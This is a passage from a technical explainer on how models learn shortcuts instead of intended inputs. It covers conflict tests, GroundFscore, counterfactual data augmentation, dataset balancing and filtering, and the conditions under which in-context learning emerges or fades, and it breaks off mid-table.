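The swapped images gave nearly the same results as the blank ones, so unfamiliar input doesn't explain the pattern. The model used the image to judge both left/right and front/back, but it got front and back reversed and did better on those without the image. Checking only for a drop in accuracy would have missed that the model used the image for front and back.

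For above and below, the image made almost no difference, and the model reached a balanced accuracy of 70% with a blank image. Liao and colleagues describe the model's behavior as a default to "above", but that can't fully explain the score, because always giving the same answer yields a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%. The model must have got some information from the question, perhaps from the names of the objects, since a lamp is more often above a table than below it.

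### Making the cue and the intended input disagree

Conflict examples show which of two channels a model follows when they disagree, whereas the tests so far show whether a channel matters at all. Testers pair the channel and the cue in combinations that training left out, as with the swapped camera angles and instructions, and check which one the model's output follows.

Testers need to record which wrong answer the model gives, because a model can fail a conflict example without following the cue. SmolVLA, for instance, failed most of its swapped episodes with the colored backgrounds but never followed the background. Liu and colleagues therefore counted three outcomes when they tested whether robots use the verb in an instruction. They set up the scene of one simulated task, such as pressing a stapler, and gave the instruction for another task with the same object, such as moving it. A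 fine-tuned π0.5 did what the instruction asked in 36% of trials, performed the scene's usual task in 52%, and did neither in 12%.

A simpler alternative is to compare the model's accuracy on a test set where the cue is present with its accuracy on one where the cue is absent or uninformative. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned small language models to classify reviews as positive or negative. In part of the training data, negative reviews were all in capitals and positive ones all in lower case. When 99% of the training data had this pattern, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on normally written reviews was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% when none of it did.

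The gap between two such test sets needs a reference point. In another experiment, Singh used the number of words shared by the premise and hypothesis as the cue. After training on data where the cue agreed with the label 99% of the time, Llama did 14.7 points better on examples that fitted the cue than on a balanced set. When the cue never agreed with the label in training, it did 17.1 points worse on them. Singh attributes the lower score to the balanced set being easier. But a cue that is always wrong predicts the label perfectly in reverse, so the model may have learned the opposite shortcut. Training with 50% agreement therefore gives a cleaner reference than training with 0%.

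### Editing one thing and holding the rest fixed

The most precise test changes a single detail. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this test to models that read the record of an AI agent's failed run and judge where the error occurred. It moves one cue within the record and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer comes from the cue. The paper also measures accuracy, because a judge can depend on a cue without following it.

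Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, used the same idea to test whether models respond to evidence they should use. They built 687 pairs of images. Both images in a pair come with the same question, but a small edit changes the right answer, for example by changing a weight's label from 8 kg to 4 kg. They report how often a model gets both images right, and a collapse rate. This is the share of pairs with the same answer to both images, among the pairs where the model got at least one right. Some of their results for 24 models, in percent:

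| Model | Both images right | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 50.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 |

Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5-mini solved similar shares of the pairs, but GPT-5-mini was far more likely to repeat its answer after the evidence had changed. A model that repeats its answer may have ignored the image, or looked at it and missed a small edit. Missed edits probably explain some of the failures, since the collapse rate fell when Zhu and colleagues made the edits larger.

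A model can also look responsive because its answers are unstable. As a control, Zhu and colleagues edited parts of the image that were irrelevant to the question. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 81% of the relevant edits, but also after 40% of the irrelevant ones. For Qwen3.6-Plus the figures were 96% and 2%.

### GroundFscore

Liu and colleagues used both kinds of edit to compute a single score for robots, GroundFscore. A null edit changes the input but not the correct action, such as adding an object away from the arm's path or paraphrasing the instruction. A causal edit changes the correct action by a known amount, such as moving the target or naming a different object. To measure that amount, they recorded an expert acting from the same starting state with and without the edit, then calculated the difference between the two movements.

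Write π(o) for the action the policy predicts from the original input o, and π(e(o)) for its prediction after edit e. Let a* be the correct action before the edit and Δa* the change that a causal edit requires. The spurious response R and the causal sensitivity S are averages over many inputs and edits:

R = average over null edits of ‖π(e(o)) − π(o)‖ / ‖a*‖

S = average over causal edits of (π(e(o)) − π(o)) · Δa* / ‖Δa*‖²

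R measures how much the policy moves when it shouldn't. S is the fraction of the required change that it makes. If the target moves 10 cm to the right and the predicted movement shifts 6 cm to the right and 3 cm forward, S is 0.6, because the dot product counts only movement along the required direction. Liu and colleagues limit both numbers to the range from 0 to 1 and combine them with a harmonic mean:

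GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) / (S + (1 − R)).

With R = 0.1 and S = 0.6, the score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72. A policy that ignores the input has a perfect R of 0, but its S is also 0, so it scores 0. A policy that reacts strongly to every edit has an R of 1 and also scores 0.

The robot without a wrist camera shows why both parts matter. An ordinary fine-tuned π0.5 reached for a distracting object near its wrist camera in 68% of trials. Without that camera, it did so in 12%, but it also selected the object it was told to pick up in 48% of trials, down from 88%. Its GroundFscore for visual edits fell from 0.28 to 0.16.

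Computing GroundFscore requires the policy's predictions on stored inputs (Liu and colleagues used 100) but no robot trials. To test whether it predicts real behavior, they compared it with failures on trials designed to trigger shortcuts, across 36 trained policies. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the policies in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. GroundFscore reached 0.72, compared with 0.44 for 1 − R alone, 0.38 for S alone and 0.31 for task success.

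The advantage over task success is 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.68, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. The comparison also somewhat favors GroundFscore, because the edits and the trials target the same kinds of shortcut. All 36 policies are versions of π0.5 trained for one pick-and-place task, so the correlation could be lower for other robots and tasks.

### Attention weights and probes

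Attention weights determine how much information a transformer passes from one position in the input to another. They show where information could flow, so a near-zero weight on the image in every layer would suggest that the model barely uses it. A large weight is weaker evidence that the model relies on the intended input, because the model may be attending to an irrelevant part of the image, as a robot does when it infers its task from the background, or later layers may discard the information. Liao and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention and correctness did not always go together on spatial questions.

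Probes can help locate a fault. If a model fails a question about an image and a probe can't recover the answer from the model's activations either, the information may have been lost early on. If the probe can recover it, the problem is more likely in how later layers use it. But Liao and colleagues found that a probe was most accurate at telling above from below, where the image mattered least. Its accuracy was 94%, compared with 85% for left or right.

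Strengthening the activations that carried the above-or-below signal raised the model's raw accuracy on those questions from 59% to 79%. The same intervention raised accuracy by almost as much, 19 points, when a gray blank replaced the image, so the gain does not prove that the model had seen the answer and needed help to use it.

Singh proposed a more selective use of probes. One probe finds the direction in the activations that separates the correct labels, another finds the direction that separates the values of the cue, and the cosine between them measures how closely they align. A high cosine is meant to indicate that the cue is affecting the answers. For the capital letters, the cosine was high and the damage was severe. When the cue was a speaker label in front of each review, probes could still read it easily but the cosine stayed near zero, and Gemma 3 1B kept 84.2% accuracy on unlabelled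 reviews even after training with the cue in 99% of the data. For Llama, the speaker label produced a 30-point gap between labelled and unlabelled reviews, twice the gap from word overlap, even though the cosine was higher for word overlap. Someone relying on a low cosine would have missed Llama's dependence on the label, which a test on unlabelled reviews revealed.

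## How is a dataset built so that the intended input is needed?

Suppose a company is training an assistant to answer customers' emails. Each training example has a system instruction to reply in French or English, an email in one of those languages, and a good reply. The instruction is the intended channel, and the email's language is a cue. The company has 1,000 examples from its support desk, where staff usually answered people in the language they wrote in:

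| | Email in French | Email in English |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to reply in French | 480 | 20 |
| Instruction to reply in English | 20 | 480 |

A model that ignores the instruction and copies the email's language picks the right language for 960 of the 1,000 examples, or 96%. Given the email's language, the instruction adds only about 0.24 bits of information about the reply language. In a balanced crossed design, each of the four combinations of email language and reply language would have 250 examples. Copying would then score 50%, and the instruction would add a full bit. No model could score well without using the instruction, provided that nothing else in the email reveals the reply language.

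### Five ways to balance the emails

The company can get four equal cells in several ways, which differ in how much new writing they require and how much data they keep.

| Operation | Examples per cell | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the missing combinations | 480 | 920 new emails with replies |
| Reverse the instruction in 460 matching examples | 250 | 460 new replies |
| Pair every email with both instructions | 500 | 1,000 new replies |
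| Put each email into a randomly chosen language | about 250 | about 500 translations |
| Discard matching examples | 20 | 920 examples lost |

Collecting new emails adds the most variety, but it is slow if few customers write in one language and want an answer in the other. Staff could write the missing emails themselves, but these emails might be shorter or more polite than real ones, which would give the model a new unintended cue.

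Reversing an instruction changes the right answer, so someone has to write a new reply. When people add examples to a training set by making small edits that change the right answer, researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data. The most thorough version pairs every email with both instructions. Each email then appears once with each answer, so no property of the email can predict the reply language, including properties nobody has thought of.

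The same kind of edit is useful for testing. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a group of examples very close to an original, each with its own correct label. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every example right. On pairs of identical emails with opposite instructions, a model that copies the email's language gets one example in each pair right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

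Randomising the cue takes less work, because the old reply is usually still valid after an email is translated. The company flips a coin to choose the language for each email, and translates the email if it isn't already in that language.

Filtering doesn't require writing new examples. The company trains a partial-input baseline that sees only the email, and discards examples that the baseline gets right. But discarding all 960 would leave only the 40 conflict examples, where a model could score 100% by always using the language that the email isn't written in. The company has to stop filtering when the cells are the same size, which leaves 80 examples in total.

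Balancing the email's language doesn't help if the answer also appears elsewhere in the input. Suppose the support software adds a line such as "Reply language: FR" to the bottom of every email. If the company balances the data by collecting or discarding emails, this line stays correct in every example, and a model can read it instead of the instruction. The line is easy to delete but hard to notice. An email-only baseline would reveal it by scoring above 50% on the balanced data. Shin and colleagues removed a similarly redundant clue when they replaced the names of surgical instruments with "the tool".

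### When two cues predict the answer together

Translating emails at random can create a new problem. Translated text often reads a little differently from text that someone wrote in that language, so whether an email is a translation can become a third cue. After the coin flips, the 1,000 emails would divide roughly like this:

| Email | Reply in French | Reply in English |
|---|---|---|
| French, original | 240 | 10 |
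| French, translated | 10 | 240 |
| English, original | 10 | 240 |
| English, translated | 240 | 10 |

Half of the French emails and half of the translated emails need a French reply, so neither an email's language nor whether it is a translation predicts the reply language by itself. But a model that can detect both scores 96% by answering originals in their own language and translations in the other one. In effect, it uses the old cue again by working out which language the customer first wrote in.

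An email-only baseline would reveal this problem if it was able to learn the combination of features, but checking one feature at a time would not. Pairing every email with both instructions would remove the problem, because a translated French email would then appear with both answers.

### Rewriting film reviews by hand

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. Workers had to reverse each review's sentiment, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" and "worst" to "wildest". Editing took about five minutes per review and about four per sentence pair, and the whole project cost $10,778.

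They then trained several models on original reviews, edited reviews or both. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT and for an older kind of network, a Bi-LSTM, which had no pretraining.

| Training data | Bi-LSTM: original reviews | Bi-LSTM: edited reviews | BERT: original reviews | BERT: edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
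| Both (3,400) | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

Training on both original and edited reviews gave good results on both kinds. In a simple word-counting model trained only on the originals, "horror" counted as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Workers had no reason to edit these words, so in the combined data each word appeared equally often with both labels, and a model trained on that data did not use them. BERT also did better on reviews from other sources. It scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews after training on the combined data, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews.

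For SNLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis. In the combined data, each original hypothesis appears with three different premises, one for each label, so the hypothesis alone predicts the label much less accurately. A hypothesis-only model trained on 8,300 ordinary examples scored 60.2% on the original test set. The same model scored 44.0% after training on 8,300 examples from the combined data, and 32.4% after training on edited pairs alone. Always giving the most common label would score slightly higher than that, at 34.7%.

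### Why the edits helped less than expected

Removing a cue from the data doesn't guarantee a better model. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared RoBERTa trained on the same 8,300 combined examples with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They tested both on MNLI, which has the same task but uses sentences from a wider range of sources. Training on the combined examples worked no better than training on the ordinary ones, though it did work better than training on the 1,700 originals alone.

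This is the right comparison if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, because the company could spend the same money on either. Edits also add less variety. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 different four-word sequences in the combined data and 60,200 in the ordinary data.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a further reason. In one example, the premise has two children eating a pizza, and an editor turns "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word now appears with both labels. A model trained on such pairs may learn to rely on the verb and ignore the number of children, so it may miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three". Anything the editor leaves unchanged no longer predicts the label, whether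 it was a misleading cue or good evidence.

To test this, they sorted edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary data. On edits that replaced one word with another, it scored 67.8%, compared with 75.2% after training on ordinary data. Accuracy on MNLI rose when they included more types of edit without adding examples. Edited data helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples in total, apparently because further edits added few new types.

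The email assistant is an easier case than the film review. All the valid evidence about the reply language is in one short instruction, so reversing that instruction is enough, as long as the company also varies the wording. The evidence in a film review is spread through the text, so no single edit changes all of it.

One response is to allow bigger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model write variations of reviews that reversed the sentiment but changed more of the wording than a minimal edit would. In some settings, training on these worked better than training on people's minimal edits.

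Language models have also made minimal edits much cheaper. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) searched SNLI for two-word phrases that predict a label, such as "nobody is", which always appeared with the contradiction label. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises to change the label, leaving the hypotheses unchanged. Román Jaimes kept only the edits that every model in a panel accepted, which gave 14,631 new pairs. The training data combined these pairs with their originals and an equal number of ordinary examples, sampled again for each pass through the data so that the model would not forget the original task.

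ELECTRA-Small, a small model, then got both members of a contrast pair right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples was 88.4%, a point lower than before. The same process produced the training and test pairs, though, so part of the gain may come from learning how GPT-5-mini edits sentences.

### Filtering without naming the cue

Hand-made edits require someone to decide what to change. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a filter called AFLite (short for lightweight adversarial filtering) that looks for predictable examples automatically. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

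1. Fine-tune a language model on a random 10% of the data and set those examples aside. Use the model to convert each remaining example into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on the embeddings in one part and use it to predict the labels in the other.
3. Score each example by how often the classifiers predicted its label correctly.
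4. Remove a batch of the highest-scoring examples, as long as their scores are above a threshold.
5. Repeat with what is left, until too few examples pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

At a strict setting, AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000 and filtered the test set in the same way. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. With 92,000 randomly chosen training examples, accuracy was 88.3%, so the smaller training set alone doesn't explain the drop. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, well above the one third expected from guessing, so some cues remained.

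Repeating the filtering steps also matters. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable examples in a single pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining examples, nearly ten points higher than after repeated filtering. In the email dataset, removing examples in small batches keeps the filter from overshooting, because an email-only classifier drops to chance once the cells are balanced.

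The evidence is mixed on whether training on a harder dataset produces a better model. RoBERTa improved on HANS when it was trained on the 182,000 examples kept by a milder filter. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs that share most of their words although the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Accuracy on its three types of pair rose from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Random samples of the same size did worse than the full data on all three. For photographs, the loss of data outweighed the benefit. The strongest image model scored 20.6% on a set of unusually difficult photos after training on all of ImageNet, 10.4% after training on the 40% that AFLite kept and 8.5% after training on a random 40%.

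AFLite can also remove examples that are easy for good reasons. Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering. The filter uses embeddings of the whole example, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut from an easy but legitimate answer. This would be a serious problem for the emails, because the instruction "reply in French" makes the reply language easy to predict, and AFLite would discard examples because they can be solved in the intended way. To avoid this, the company should give the filter only the email.

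### Should every cue be balanced?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task meant to require language understanding, no single feature should be informative by itself. For example, every label should be equally likely when a particular word is present, even a word like "amazing" in a film review. The word appears more often in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also follow "not" or be used sarcastically.

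They also explain why more data doesn't remove such biases. Suppose a writer comes up with balanced examples but rejects a share r of the negative reviews that contain "amazing". The word then appears with a positive label 1/(2 − r) of the time. For r = 0.5 that is two thirds, however many examples the writer produces.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing single words is not enough. Their toy training set contains four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

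They then argue that a dataset can be balanced too much. If every pair of words is also equally common with both labels, "not good" appears in positive texts as often as in negative ones, and there is nothing left to learn. In general, balancing every combination of features up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label. They leave open whether a useful intermediate level of balancing exists and whether an algorithm could find it.

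The first half of their argument has experimental support. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) planted two cues in several small datasets and used standard methods to train BERT not to rely on one of them, the "known" cue. In a task about synonyms and antonyms, ordinary training gave answers that matched the other cue 75% of the time, where 50% would mean no reliance. When they gave less weight to examples containing the known cue, this rose to 99.9%. Accuracy on examples with neither cue hardly changed, at 67.1% compared with 67.6%. Someone who tested only for reliance on the known cue would have concluded that the method worked.

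Designers can balance the cues completely without destroying the evidence when they can vary the intended part of the input independently of the rest. In a film review, the cues and the evidence are the same words, so complete balance destroys both. In the email dataset, the cues are in the email and the evidence is in the instruction. The company can pair each email with both instructions, which balances every combination of features in the email while the instruction still determines the answer.

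Even then, Schwartz and Stanovsky question whether balancing the training data is desirable. They point out that people often leave things unsaid, so a reader needs sensible defaults. A system asked who the US president is should normally name the current one, although the right answer is different if the conversation is about 2019 or a television series. Balancing away such associations would remove useful knowledge. They make an exception for social stereotypes, because the default itself does harm.

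The email assistant also needs a default for when it gets no instruction about language, which should presumably be to answer in the customer's. The company could add 250 emails that have no such instruction and are answered in their own language. Copying the email's language would then be correct for 750 of the 1,250 emails, or 60%, so the email's language would again help predict the answer's language, and the dataset would break Gardner and colleagues' rule. The dataset would still be better, because the email's language would predict the answer's only when there was no instruction to follow. This fits Schwartz and Stanovsky's suggestion that datasets should have richer context, so that models learn when an association holds instead of never learning it.

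They also suggest letting models abstain or ask a question. They gave a fine-tuned RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film, but the model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Training examples with unclear input, where the right response is to ask, would give a model an alternative to guessing from words like "great". But abstaining can also become a shortcut if it is the right response in most of the training examples.

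Finally, they propose replacing large-scale fine-tuning with a few examples or none. This avoids cues in the fine-tuning data, but they acknowledge that it doesn't remove cues the model learned in pretraining.

Recent work on large language models still uses balanced data as the standard to match. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove a known cue after training. An editing model rewrites each input once for every value of the cue, and the final prediction is the average over these versions. Suppose the assistant cannot interpret an instruction and relies on the email's language instead, giving French a probability of 96% for a French email and 4% for its English translation. The average is 50%, whichever version the customer sent.

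Across six language models and two text-classification benchmarks, their best method often came close to fine-tuning on balanced data. It needs no retraining, but it requires a reliable editor, several queries per input and someone who knows what the cue is. It also can't make up for what the model didn't learn in training. If the assistant never learned to read the instruction, averaging would give 50% on every email.

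### Checking for cues that the repair has added

Edits can strengthen existing cues. Joshi and He found that the link between negation and contradiction in SNLI was stronger in the edited data than in the originals. On one set of examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

An edit can also change more than its author intended. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to improve or worsen one quality of an answer, and notes that other properties may change along with it. To counter this, it adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties.

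For individual words, Gardner and colleagues propose a simple statistical test. Let n be the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ the share of them with a particular label, and p₀ the share expected if the word is uninformative. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

In the unbalanced email data, 480 of the 500 French emails need a French reply, so z = (0.96 − 0.5)/√(0.25/500), or about 21. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing all of them requires a strict z cut-off of about 5 to avoid false alarms. With two equally common labels, a word that appears in 100 examples passes that cut-off if 75% of them have the same label, while a word that appears in 10,000 examples passes at 52.5%.

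Such small imbalances do seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input and compared the words with the highest and lowest z for each label. The high-scoring words raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more. (Single words are very unusual input, so the effect in normal sentences may be different.)

They recommend running this test on the edited examples separately, and making edits that change the right answer only about half the time. If every edit changes the answer, words the editor left alone become associated with the opposite label in the edited set. Adding an equal number of originals cancels this out, as it did with "horror" and "romantic", but the edited set alone is still unbalanced. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, a typical word's label changed in 43% of edits, and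 almost none of the words in the edited questions were significantly biased. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the biases were about as strong as before.

Another check is to train a classifier to tell edited examples from originals. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT classified 77.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For sentence pairs, it did about as well as always choosing the more common answer. A recognisable edit is harmless if it doesn't help predict the label, either alone or combined with another feature. The translated emails would fail the second condition, so the company should also compare the labels of edited and original examples within each language.

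These tests find only patterns that someone has already defined, unless a partial-input baseline happens to learn another. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose new surface patterns from batches of training examples shown without their labels. For each pattern, the model also writes a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains it. Researchers can then count how often each pattern occurs with each label, and add it to texts or remove it to see whether a trained classifier depends on it.

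The company should look for cues in the instruction as well as the email. If every instruction to reply in French is written in French, the assistant can copy the instruction's language without understanding what it asks for. Pairing each email with both instructions would not remove this shortcut, and an email-only baseline would not reveal it, because it would still score 50%. To remove the shortcut, the company has to include instructions written in one language that ask for a reply in the other, such as "Reply in French" and "Répondez en anglais".

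## What makes a model learn from its context rather than from memory?

The cues so far were all in the input, such as a camera angle, a word or the language of an email. A model can also answer without the intended input by using its parametric knowledge, the knowledge stored in its weights. Suppose an assistant gets the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" with an article about the novel. It can find the answer in the article or recall Mary Shelley from earlier training. Both methods give the right answer, so training rewards both.

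A model can also rely on either context or memory when a prompt contains worked examples. In-context learning means inferring a task from the prompt, with no change to the weights. In-weights learning means storing an association during training and recalling it later. If a prompt shows film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", a model can work out the task from the examples, or it can recognise those two words and perform the sentiment classification it learned in training.

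Whether the context is necessary therefore depends on the model as well as the data. A model needs the article only if it has never come across *Frankenstein*.

### Labels for handwritten characters

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied when small transformers learn from context rather than from memory. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence showed eight images, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

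In a "bursty" sequence, the ninth image's character also appears three times among the first eight, so the model can find a match and copy its label. A second character also appears three times, so the model can't succeed by giving the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, the images are random, so there is usually no match and the model has to recall the label from memory.

To measure in-context learning, Chan and colleagues showed the trained models four examples each of two characters absent from the training data, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Guessing would be right half the time. To measure in-weights learning, they asked the models for the usual label of a familiar character that did not appear earlier in the sequence. Guessing would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

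The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the better the models learned from context and the worse they recalled stored labels. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and so did training on all 20 drawings of each character instead of one. The last result surprised Chan and colleagues, because varied drawings also make matches harder to recognise.

Burstiness makes the context useful more often, and the other two changes make memorising harder. A model that memorises has to learn 1,600 separate associations, each from fewer appearances, while a single matching rule covers every character. None of these changes makes the context necessary, since a model with a perfect memory could always answer without the examples.

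Chan and colleagues also tried a change that does make the context necessary. They gave each character several labels, picked one at random for each sequence and used it throughout that sequence. With four equally common labels, a model that remembers all of them perfectly still has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which one applies, and a matching example in the context removes that uncertainty. This change also increased in-context learning.

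A useful model needs both abilities, but in these experiments one weakened as the other grew, except when some characters were much more common than others. When a character's frequency was proportional to 1/rank, roughly as word frequencies are in natural languages, a model could memorise the ten most common characters and still learn new ones from context, though it never memorised the rare ones. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) likewise reports stronger in-context learning when the data has more rare classes.

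The architecture matters too. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters did not learn from context on the same data.

### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences, so that copying from the context could solve every training example. They tested the models on sequences in which the characters had new labels, so that recall gave the wrong answer. Accuracy on these sequences rose and then declined until the ability to use the context had disappeared. Meanwhile, recall slowly improved and the training loss kept falling, so the loss did not reveal the decline.

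Adding layers did not consistently help. More characters and more drawings per character both raised the peak, but more characters slowed the decline, while more drawings per character made it steeper. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, at least up to a point.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the fading as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. One of their tasks involves urns with different mixtures of balls. The model sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next ball. A "memorising predictor" assumes that the urn is one of those used in training. A "generalising predictor" assumes that it could contain any mixture. With two colors, the generalising predictor gives the probability of red after r red balls in n draws as

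(r + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose there were only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%. After three red balls and one white, the memorising predictor is nearly certain that it has the first urn and gives red a probability of 89%. The generalising predictor gives 67%. If the urn really is one of the two, memorising is better. But if someone brings a new urn with 60% red balls, then after 60 reds in 100 draws the generalising predictor gives 60%, while the memorising predictor still gives 90%, because it can only choose between the urns it knows. (Both predictors read the draws, so a model can use its context and still depend on memory for what the context might mean.)

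Memorising gives a lower training loss, but it requires storing every urn. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks tend to learn simpler solutions at first, and that the advantage in loss counts for more as training goes on. A model should therefore generalise early in training and memorise later. Adding urns increases the amount to store, which delays the switch, and the delay grows faster than the number of urns. A formula based on these assumptions, with three fitted parameters, predicted the outputs of small transformers almost perfectly throughout training on three kinds of task.

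Longer training made the two-feature model rely more on the intended feature because its dataset contained conflict examples. The urn data contains no draws from new urns, so nothing in it penalises memorising.

### Easier matches and harder labels

Burstiness alone does not always make a model learn from its context. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) tried it on three sets of photographs and on EEG recordings of brain activity, and the models did not learn from context at all.

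They trace the failure to the two steps that copying a label requires. One part of the network has to attach information about each image to the label that follows it, and another has to find the image most like the query. Neither step lowers the loss until the other works, so training does little to develop either. Judging similarity between photographs is also difficult.

Bratulić and colleagues therefore put an exact copy of the query image among the examples. This makes the matching example easy to find, so the network can learn to attach labels to images. In-context learning then appeared on all three sets of photographs, including for new classes whose test images were not copies. On Omniglot, a single exact copy was enough to produce in-context learning without burstiness, and the ability faded less.

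They also made memorising harder by giving the query's class a wrong label in 20% of sequences. In bursty sequences they gave the matching examples the same wrong label, so the model could get the expected answer from the context but not from memory. With this change, models learned from context even with only 200 characters, where they had previously memorised. On EEG recordings, burstiness alone gave 33% to 34% accuracy on three new datasets, where guessing scores 33%. Wrong labels raised accuracy to 35% to 39%. Adding exact copies as well raised it to 38% to 48%, which is still close to guessing on the weakest dataset.

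### Choosing which examples to show

Large language models can learn from context, but fine-tuning on a specific task often weakens this ability. A common remedy is to include worked examples in the fine-tuning prompts. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on translation, database queries and semantic parsing (turning a sentence into a formal command), and found that how well this works depends on how developers choose the examples.

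Models fine-tuned on prompts with randomly chosen examples learned to ignore the examples, because random examples seldom help with the query. At test time, including an example very close to the query hardly improved their accuracy. With such an example in the prompt, they were less accurate than models fine-tuned without any examples.

When the prompts contained the most similar examples available, the models used them. But in most settings they did worse on queries with no close match, and they were more likely to copy from the prompt indiscriminately. If every example in a prompt is relevant, a model never has to work out which ones are. This is the same degeneracy as in the case of the robot that never saw an empty grasp.

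Malu and colleagues tested for indiscriminate copying by shuffling the answers in a prompt. For example, a prompt might contain three English sentences with German translations, where one of the sentences is a paraphrase of the query. After the shuffle, each sentence has the wrong translation. A model that finds the sentence closest to the query will give the translation now attached to the paraphrase, whereas a model that copies indiscriminately may give either of the others. Prompts like this don't occur in normal use, so the test shows how a model selects what to copy, not how often it will make mistakes.

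Their solution mixes prompts with random examples, prompts with similar examples, and prompts with one similar example among random ones. Some of the prompts also include a paraphrase of the query with its correct answer. Models trained on this mixture were among the best at every level of similarity, and they kept both abilities without the extra copying. Removing the paraphrases lowered accuracy on queries with a very close match, and removing the similar examples lowered it on queries with a moderately close match.

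### Labels without a meaning

In ordinary instruction tuning, a prompt often describes the task through an instruction, the names of the labels and the examples, so a model can do the task without using the examples. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) deleted the instruction and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar", so that the model could work out the task only from the examples.

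They symbol-tuned several sizes of Flan-PaLM, a language model already trained to follow instructions, using 22 datasets and about 30,000 symbols. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eleven new tasks, before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| The test prompt contains examples and | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
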